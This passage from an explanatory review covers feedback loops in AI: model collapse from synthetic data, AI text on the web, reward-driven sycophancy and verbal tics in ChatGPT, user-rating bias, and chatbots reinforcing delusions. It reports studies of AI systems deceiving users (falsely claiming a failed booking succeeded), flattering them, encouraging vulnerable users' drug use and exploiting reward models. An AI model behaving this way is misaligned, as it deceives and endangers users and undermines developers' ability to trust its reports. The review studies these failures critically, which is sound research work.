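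A bounded error can still be large. In the regression example, the models end up with 64% more error than the first model, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation produces a worse final model than training on real data alone. Accumulation's advantage over replacement also depends on how fast the datasets grow. In the setting that *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) analyses, accumulation helps when every generation produces the same amount of data, but brings no extra benefit when each produces more than the last.

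### Disagreement over what counts as collapse

Some of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Three define collapse as a sharp rise, any rise, or a rise without limit in the average error on real data. Four define it as a change in the model's output, in which variety shrinks towards nothing, distinct groups vanish or blur together, rare cases disappear, or the model produces things that real data would never contain. The last concerns how much a model gains from additional training data.

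These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same result. In a 2023 experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, a face generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

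Schaeffer and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in the work of Shumailov and colleagues. In the bell-curve theorem, the average distance from the truth grows without limit because the fitted mean wanders further and further from the true mean, not because the variance vanishes. In the Wikipedia experiment, the error levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model, which would not count as collapse under a definition that requires unlimited growth.

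Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate how long total collapse would take. If each generation trains only on samples from the one before, the expected time until only one outcome remains grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. They put the supply of public text at about a quadrillion tokens and conclude that developers could train trillions of models before total collapse began to show. Rare outcomes can disappear much sooner, as the earlier example showed, where the rare disease had a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation.

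*Position* predicts no catastrophic rise in average error, because real developers keep their old data, collect more and filter it better. But it does predict that models will lose rare cases and some distinct groups of cases, though according to the paper nobody knows how many or how quickly. This forecast is a judgement, which the paper argues for by weighing studies according to how realistic they are. Two of its four authors had also worked on the accumulation study.

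### How much real data is enough?

Developers who collect web pages usually get new human text and new synthetic text together, with no reliable way to tell them apart. Turgeman and Tirer analysed this situation for the bell curve. In each round, a new batch joins the pool, and part of the batch is real. They proved that the fitted curve approaches the true one if, and only if, this sum grows without limit:

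sum over all rounds of (real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of the whole pool)

If all batches are the same size, batch t makes up roughly 1/t of the pool. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so any fixed share of real data is enough, even 1%. The real share can also shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough, for example like 1/log t but not like 1/√t.

This guarantee applies to the very long run, and the error can shrink extremely slowly. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error in the mean falls about as fast as it would with purely real data, so reducing it to a tenth requires multiplying the number of rounds by about ten. With 90% synthetic data, the equations imply that the same reduction requires multiplying the number of rounds by about 100,000.

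The requirement looks far stricter in *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026). The paper models a system that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes, as a language model chooses among tokens, and that may favour likely outcomes more strongly than its training data do. The paper's condition for stability depends on the probability of the rarest outcome. If that probability is 1% and the system samples without this extra preference for likely outcomes, meeting the condition takes about 20,000 human examples for every synthetic one. Meeting the condition guarantees stability, but a system that falls short of it may still be stable. The paper uses a stricter measure of error than earlier work, whose measure became too lenient when there were many possible outcomes.

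A fixed share of real data may also fail to remove an error that every generation repeats. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies image generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step. For numerical reasons, these systems stop slightly before the end, which leaves a little noise in the output. The paper assumes perfect learning and fresh real data in every round, yet finds that this leftover noise is enough to make the models drift away from the real data.

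The drift stops at a blurred version of the real data. If a share α of the training data is fresh each round, the final output has been blurred 1/α times on average, or twice with 50% fresh data and ten times with 10%. Blurring removes fine detail much faster than broad shapes. Khelifa and colleagues prove that developers can prevent the blur from building up by stopping closer to the end in each new generation.

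These results conflict less than they seem to, because they involve different kinds of error. In the bell-curve model, the errors are random, so they average out as more real data come in. The leftover noise adds error in the same direction every time, so the error settles at a permanent level, like the fresh error in the simple model of gain and correction.

### Where accumulation fails

Keeping all the old data does not always prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs families of distributions that maximum likelihood learns correctly from real data, but for which models collapse rapidly once synthetic data accumulate. These deliberately built counterexamples show that the theorems ruling out collapse do not hold without their assumptions.

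Failures can also occur before training starts. When a dataset has thousands of variables, analysts often rank them by how closely they relate to the outcome and keep only the top-ranked ones. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines what happens when an earlier model supplies the outcomes for this ranking. If that model's errors push an important variable below an unimportant one, analysts may discard the important one, and no later model can use it.

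Zhang and Chen tested this on a dataset with 71 observations and measurements of 4,088 genes. Over successive generations, three ranking methods chose genes that differed more and more from those they had chosen using real outcomes. Models then trained on these genes predicted worse, even when trained with real outcomes. The accompanying theory assumes a linear relation in which only a few variables matter. Under that assumption, accumulation works only if the important variables still rank above the others in the pooled data. A larger sample makes the ranking more precise but doesn't correct it if it is wrong.

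A rare category can also lose its typical examples while its overall count stays high. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained an image generator for six rounds on small pictures of clothing, with bags as the rare category. They mixed fresh real pictures with synthetic ones and deliberately disturbed some of the synthetic ones. At the end, an automatic classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The disturbance had made some other items look vaguely like bags and made real-looking bags less typical, so a count of bags alone would not have shown the loss.

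That experiment is far from commercial practice because Zhang and colleagues replaced the synthetic data each round and used just 128 examples at a time in their main tests. But it does show that a rare category may keep its size while its content degrades, so the claim that "rare cases survive" is ambiguous.

Selecting only the best synthetic examples can cause a similar problem. *Success Can Still Fail* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Ferbach and colleagues, who found that, assuming idealised training, this selection can make a model concentrate on the outputs people prefer and produce less varied ones overall.

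### Several models learning from one another

Most of these studies follow one model and its descendants, but a new model trained on web data learns from the output of many others. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network, with an arrow from each source of data to each model trained on it. They count a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data.

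Suppose model A is trained only on its own output, and model B on both A's output and human text. Model C is trained only on human text, and model D only on C's output. According to the theorem, A collapses and causes B to collapse too, even though B is trained on human text in every round. C does not collapse, and neither does D, which is never trained on human text directly. Whether a model collapses depends on whether the data of each of its sources can be traced back to something stable, such as human text or an older model that no longer changes.

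Wu and colleagues prove this for linear regression and, as samples grow ever larger, for a broad class of other statistical models. They assume that all the models are meant to learn the same thing and that each trains only on the latest round of data, as under replacement. Their result helps explain why developers can successfully train a small model entirely on the answers of a larger one, which serves as C. This common technique is called distillation.

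Few experiments have yet studied many interacting models. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) reviews earlier work, including simulations in which small errors compounded as models learned from each other, and notes that one of the studies tested only two models.

### How much of the web is synthetic?

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the US polling and research organisation Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Of the 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Many of the other pages predated ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among pages dated after that release, the share was 35%.

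The share also depends on the kind of site, as these percentages from the Pew sample show:

| Period | .com | .org | .edu | .gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Second half of 2024 | 4.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| First half of 2026 | 9.4% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The detector flagged about 1% of the 2022 pages from before ChatGPT. Very few of those can have been AI-written, so the figure gives an idea of how often it wrongly flags human writing. The Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 pages through a second detector from the same company, Pangram, and the two agreed on 96% of them. Both classify most pages as human-written, so they would agree often by chance alone. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.61. The first detector gives each page a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted every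 page that scored 0.2 or more, so the 10% includes pages that people wrote with some help from AI.

The 35% figure is less reliable than the 10% figure. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date that software can read, and those pages are not a random sample. The archive also leaves out most pages that require a login or payment.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figure as Pew. Dolezal and colleagues took monthly samples of new websites from the Internet Archive between August 2022 and May 2025. By the end, about 35% were AI-generated or AI-assisted. The sampling was independent of Pew's, but both studies used a Pangram detector, so they could share its errors.

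They then tested six common fears about AI text and found evidence for two of them. As the share of AI text grew, pages became more alike in meaning and more cheerful in tone. Pairs of AI pages were 33% more similar in meaning than pairs of other pages, and AI pages scored more than twice as high for positive sentiment.

The researchers found no significant sign that factual errors had increased, that writing styles had become more uniform, that pages linked to fewer outside sources, or that texts had become longer and emptier. Most of the US adults they surveyed believed in all of these effects, and 83% thought that individual styles were disappearing. With only 33 monthly samples, the study could have missed a modest effect. The measure of style did move towards uniformity, but not by enough to rule out chance.

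The loss of variety in meaning is the finding most relevant to model collapse, because developers who collect recent web pages will also collect this narrower text. But old human-written pages remain online, and if about a third of new text is synthetic, that is still below the half at which progress starts to slow in Turgeman and Tirer's bell-curve model. The comparison is loose, because web text does not follow a bell curve and comes from many different models. Developers also filter what they collect, with mixed success.

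### Why the best models keep improving

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, August 2026) still described collapse as inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data, and as generally irreversible. The experiments in which synthetic data replaced the original data support the first claim. But collapse is irreversible only for developers who no longer have the original data, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading companies collected theirs long ago.

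The leading models have kept improving. Marchi and colleagues write that developers now routinely train large language models on synthetic data, and Turgeman and Tirer note that models have improved dramatically even though uncurated web data is still in common use. This is strong evidence against the prediction that synthetic text in training data would soon make new models useless. The improvement also fits the theory, because developers add to their existing data instead of replacing it, and they deliberately generate much of their synthetic data and can check it before use.

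The improvement in newer models is much weaker evidence that synthetic data do no harm. Newer models have more computing power, more data and better training methods, and any of these could outweigh a loss in performance from synthetic data. To measure that loss, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the synthetic data and one with the same amount of human data. That would be extremely expensive at the scale of the leading models.

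Overall scores are also a poor measure of performance on rare cases. Suppose 1% of the questions in a test concern rare cases, and accuracy on them falls from 80% in the old model to 40% in the new one. If accuracy on the other questions rises from 80% to 82%, the total score rises from 80% to 81.6%. The developers would report an improvement, although the new model gets three times as many of the rare cases wrong. Shumailov and colleagues warn that rare cases often concern marginalised groups, who would bear most of the loss.

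## How do user ratings and training rewards push a chatbot off course?

Chatbot developers also feed a model's output back to it selectively, by scoring its responses and training it to produce more of whatever scored well. If the scores reward an unintended habit, such as flattery or overuse of a particular word, the next version shows that habit more often, and developers then score and train on that version's responses. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has described two such failures in detail. In one, an automatic score led the chatbot to mention goblins frequently. In the other, ChatGPT began to flatter users after an update that, among other changes, gave their ratings more influence on training.

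### From ratings to rewards

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the usual training procedure. Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many prompts and learns from reward signals based on its answers. OpenAI combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

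Some signals come from a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. The most common formula for turning those choices into scores is

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If people prefer answer A to answer B in 55 comparisons out of 100, A's score is only about 0.2 higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can turn such a slight preference into a strong habit. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.) In the paper's idealised version, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. β measures how strongly training favours high scores.

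Suppose a user states a false belief, and before this training the model agrees 20% of the time. If all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another, the formula gives these results:

| Training pressure β | Model agrees, if raters prefer agreement 55 to 45 | Model agrees, if raters prefer correction 55 to 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
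| 20 | 93% | 0.5% |

Training can therefore increase sycophancy or nearly eliminate it, depending on whether raters tend to favour agreement or correction. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring response from larger and larger sets of candidates, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

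High-scoring answers can also become training examples. In rejection sampling, developers generate several answers to a prompt, keep the best-scoring one and fine-tune the model on it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, using prompts from recent conversations to build a new set of examples for every update. A quirk that raises an answer's score can therefore enter the next model both through the reward and through the selected examples.

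### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one quirk through several generations of models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

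The numbers did not seem especially alarming at the time. One "little goblin" in a metaphor does no harm. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs, so identifying one requires many comparable answers.

The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4. A second investigation found them concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be a playful, wise and unapologetically nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

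OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI does not explain why goblins scored better than other whimsical words.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions as in answers with them.

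OpenAI describes the result as a feedback loop. Training rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happened to mention creatures. The model then mentioned creatures more often in the answers it generated during training. Developers reused some of those answers as fine-tuning examples, which made the model still more likely to mention goblins. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. The data also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unusually often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

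OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. Employees noticed as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction there that suppresses the mentions but doesn't remove the underlying tendency. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the creatures back.

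The evidence that the reward encouraged the creature words is stronger than the evidence that reused answers then spread them. The audit links the reward to the words, and their concentration in Nerdy responses is consistent with that link. OpenAI also found the words in the fine-tuning data, but it reports no experiment that trained the same model with and without those examples. It is therefore unclear how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from reused answers and how much from the reward's direct effect on other conversations.

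The blog post *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026) reports that goblin use grew about fortyfold under the Nerdy personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but fell by 3.2% under the default personality. This is hard to reconcile with the nearly equal growth under the two personalities during training. The habit may have reached ordinary conversations mainly with GPT-5.5, as would be expected if reused examples spread it, but these figures aren't enough to confirm that.

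In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated when a habit spreads in this way. They fine-tuned two small open models to show four habits, such as mentioning goblins, under 15 sets of instructions. A habit spread more widely when the training instructions put the model in an internal state close to its default one. Distance from the default correlated with how confined the habit stayed, at 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

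In a further test, the researchers first trained a "playful" persona to answer ordinary text as the default persona would, then taught it a habit. The gap between the sycophancy rate under the playful instructions and the average rate elsewhere fell from 26 percentage points to less than 6. For goblins, the gap shrank only from 62 points to 51. These models learned from examples that always contained the word "goblin", not from a reward, so the experiment explains how the habit could have spread in ChatGPT but doesn't establish that this was the cause.

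### The flattering update

A year before the goblin investigation, OpenAI had a more serious failure. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

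OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, dated 2 May, is more guarded. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined".

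One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had "likely" amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI did not report any test in which it removed the changes one at a time. The popular claim that thumbs-up ratings made ChatGPT sycophantic therefore goes further than OpenAI did.

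Adding a reward based on user ratings can make training favour flattery over honesty, even if the ratings measure users' tastes accurately. Suppose an honest answer scores 7 on the primary signal and 6 with users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If users' ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 6.9 to 6.3. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.6. The order changes at 25%, although the individual scores stay the same. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

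Before the launch, the update did well in offline tests in areas such as maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a sycophancy test, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI launched the update on the strength of the test results despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

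The A/B test was a poor check on this change. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn better ratings, so a good result could mean that the answers were better or merely more pleasing.

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to stop a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline tests and A/B experiments, and check more thoroughly whether models follow its published behaviour principles. Volunteers would try some models before launch, and OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. When it made these commitments, OpenAI could not yet show how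 well they worked.

In the earlier statement, OpenAI had also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback, to steer models away from sycophancy through training and system prompts, and to let users choose among several default personalities. The goblins later came from training for this kind of personality choice.

### What users reward

Few users rate anything, so ratings are another case of selective labels. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes a hypothetical product that receives 5 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down for every 100 interactions. If half of its answers are good, users approve 10% of the good answers and reject 20% of the bad ones. Anyone who counted only the ratings would conclude that a third of the answers were good.

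Users' tendency to complain more than praise varies with the conversation, which causes problems for training. If it were constant, ratings would still allow a fair comparison between two versions. Nie and colleagues report several examples from Meta, which trained models to predict its users' reactions. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the predictor favoured long answers over useful questions. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and compliments are common, so the predictor learned to favour flattery. The mix of positive and negative ratings differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor could score the type of conversation instead of the quality of the answer. It also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

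Shapira and colleagues suspect a further problem when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer, as happens with thumbs ratings. A user who holds a false belief may prefer an answer that reflects it, whereas an independent rater may know better. The researchers have not tested this conjecture.

The largest study of real ratings, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, hand over their moral judgements or act against their own values. In 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share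 of thumbs-up than the average.

The pattern changed when a conversation showed signs of actual harm. If users appeared to have adopted a false belief, approval was still above average, perhaps because they did not know the belief was false. If they appeared to have judged or acted against their own values, approval was well below average, and users expressed regret in many of these conversations. Ratings were optional, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better answer. The data therefore show that ratings often fail to penalise risky answers, but not that users approved of those answers because they were risky.

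### Training directly on user feedback

Before either of OpenAI's cases, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how such ratings could affect a model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had a small model with safety training talk to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the model on the ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the cycle.

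Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with software that always failed, and users who learned of the failure tended to give a thumbs-down. Users could not see the failed attempt, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about temptations such as drug use and rewarded the model for encouraging them, which it learned to do. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged those users and gave the other 98% suitable advice.

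The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples did little to stop the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed, and they did not change at all when 2% of users were vulnerable.

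Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected trouble, and none of the ratings came from real people. Their experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted deception, but provide little evidence of how often it would do so in a product.

Later evidence from companies shows a weaker effect, partly because they seldom train on raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model trained on people's choices, that was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead a chatbot to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. This neither increased nor reduced the share of harmful answers by much. The preference model did not show the clear bias found in the raw ratings, but it did not reliably correct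 the problem.

Meta's engineers released eight versions of its chatbot characters between August 2024 and April 2025, and seven of them raised user engagement in week-long live tests. The exception was version 12, for which the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The reward model trained on user conversations had scored its answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual win rate of 50% to 65%, but a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the first reward model. They now aim to keep such win rates below 65%, and they use predicted thumbs-up ratings only to help select training examples, not as a direct reward.

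Emoji use also jumped around version 12. In a separate experiment, the engineers removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so it could no longer reward them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations it trained on. Correcting a reward may not be enough if the training prompts still contain the old style.

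Meta's later versions restored engagement growth, which shows that a team can keep this kind of loop stable by its own measure. Engagement is a reasonable measure for an entertainment product, but it does not show whether users are better informed or better off.

### When feedback helps

User feedback is still useful to developers. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* reported that training with people's feedback had made its models better at following instructions, more truthful and less toxic. OpenAI also noted in its account of the GPT-4o failure that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

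Written comments can be even more useful. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in 500 good answers. For example, they deleted the condition from a database command so that it would erase every user instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked two models to improve the answers, with or without a simulated user's comment. The larger model fixed 86% of the errors without the comment and 96% with it, while the smaller model fixed 43% without it and 78% with it.

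With comments from real conversations, the larger model's rate rose from 70% to 89% and the smaller one's from 26% to 53%. These figures are less certain because another model judged whether each problem had been solved, and on the real conversations its judgments matched those of human checkers only slightly more often than expected by chance.

Even a sincere and accurate comment may be the wrong thing to train on. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort the real comments and found that only 48% contained advice that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan, a chatbot that learned from that correction might give vegan recipes to everyone.

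Whether feedback helps or misleads depends largely on what the user could know when giving it. A programmer who runs the suggested code and reports the error message adds information that the model lacked. Feedback adds no such information when a traveller cannot see that a booking failed, or when someone approves an answer because it repeats their own mistake. Timing also matters because a person may like a suggested message to an ex-partner and regret it only after sending it. Anthropic's data include some of that regret because users returned to the same conversation, but an immediate thumbs-up would not have recorded it.

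Using another model as the judge does not remove the difficulty. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a strong model to choose between two revisions in real conversations where only the revision made with the user's comment had solved the problem. The judge chose that revision in 34% of cases when a larger model had written the revisions, and in 54% when a smaller one had. A developer who relied on this judge might conclude that users' comments were worthless and discard corrections that the models needed.

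## How can a loop distort people and a running system without retraining?

The goblins and the flattering update both came from further training, but a loop can also run without changing the model. A chatbot's input for each reply includes its own earlier answers in the conversation. Some systems also take in notes they saved in earlier sessions, web pages, or work that other copies of the model have submitted. A system's answers may also change its users' minds, which then affects what they type next.

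### How people pick up a model's bias

The best-controlled evidence about people comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*), a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

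The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers it was trained on were noisy. When the researchers gave it correct labels but switched 3% of them to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. When they gave it random labels with the same slight tilt towards "more sad", it gave that answer every time. Similarly, Taori and Hashimoto's photo-tagging model labelled everyone a nurse because the photos gave no other clue.

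A new group of 50 people then judged 300 sets each. After every answer, they saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. Before working with the classifier, this group had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With it, the share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% in the first 50 sets to 61% in the last 50. They gave these first answers before seeing the classifier's answer for the same set, so they had learned its bias and were not merely copying. The average increase over the session was 0.84 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call a large effect.

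The effect did not appear when people took the classifier's place. A second group studied the first group's answers and then answered "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not significantly more than the first group. A third group then saw the second group's answers and picked up no measurable bias. People in the third group changed their answer in 11% of disagreements with another person, compared with 33% when the disagreement was with the classifier.

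Participants were influenced both by the answers they saw and by whether they believed those answers came from an AI or a person. Their share of "more sad" answers reached only 55% by the end when they believed that the classifier was a person. It also reached 55% when they believed that another person's answers came from an AI, although those answers were barely biased.

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots went from left to right. A program that overstated the share by 25 percentage points raised their own estimates by about 2 points (0.28 standard deviations). An accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, so people can also learn from a machine to be more accurate. The two programs influenced people about equally, but the participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

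In the third experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator, for photos of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants had to pick the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38% of the time afterwards. A comparison group that looked at abstract patterns instead showed no significant change.

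In the face task, a bias of 3 points in the first group became 15 points in the classifier. In the last group, the bias averaged 6 points and reached 11 by the end. One pass through the loop therefore multiplied the bias by between two and four. This estimate of the loop gain is rough because the last group had more practice than the first, and practice alone tended to remove the bias. The researchers did not train a second classifier on the last group's answers, so the experiment does not show whether another pass would have increased the bias again. They also did not test whether the bias lasted beyond the session.

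### False beliefs in long conversations

The classifier gave the same answer whatever the participant thought, but a chatbot's answer depends on what the user has just written. If a user suggests a false idea and the chatbot agrees, the user may state it more firmly, and the chatbot may then agree with the firmer version. News reports call the severe cases "AI psychosis", although psychosis usually involves more than delusions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases.

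Clinicians have begun to publish case reports. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) reports on a 19-year-old who was already being treated for psychosis when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, some of which suggested she had supernatural powers.

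Each of these patients had another possible cause of illness. The man had taken drugs, the 19-year-old's delusions came before his heaviest chatbot use, and the girl arrived at hospital with a fever after a week without sleep. A case report can document what a chatbot wrote to someone who was ill, but not how that person would have fared without it. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism they call provisional, in which a user's vulnerability and pattern of use combine with the chatbot's flattery and invented facts.

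#### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the complete chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Most were from conversations with GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update OpenAI had withdrawn. The researchers had another model label every message, and its labels matched theirs 78% of the time in a sample they checked by hand.

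The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5% they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21% they claimed or implied that they were sentient. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they did after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to write and receive them.

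These percentages don't measure how common delusional conversations are, because Moore and colleagues looked for people who had come to harm. They also had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used what appears to be the same set of logs to study who was influencing whom. In their statistical model, every message that endorses a delusion makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with time. For each of four paths of influence, they estimated the initial strength and the half-life, which is the number of turns it takes for the influence to halve. The strengths are in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

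| Path of influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User to their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

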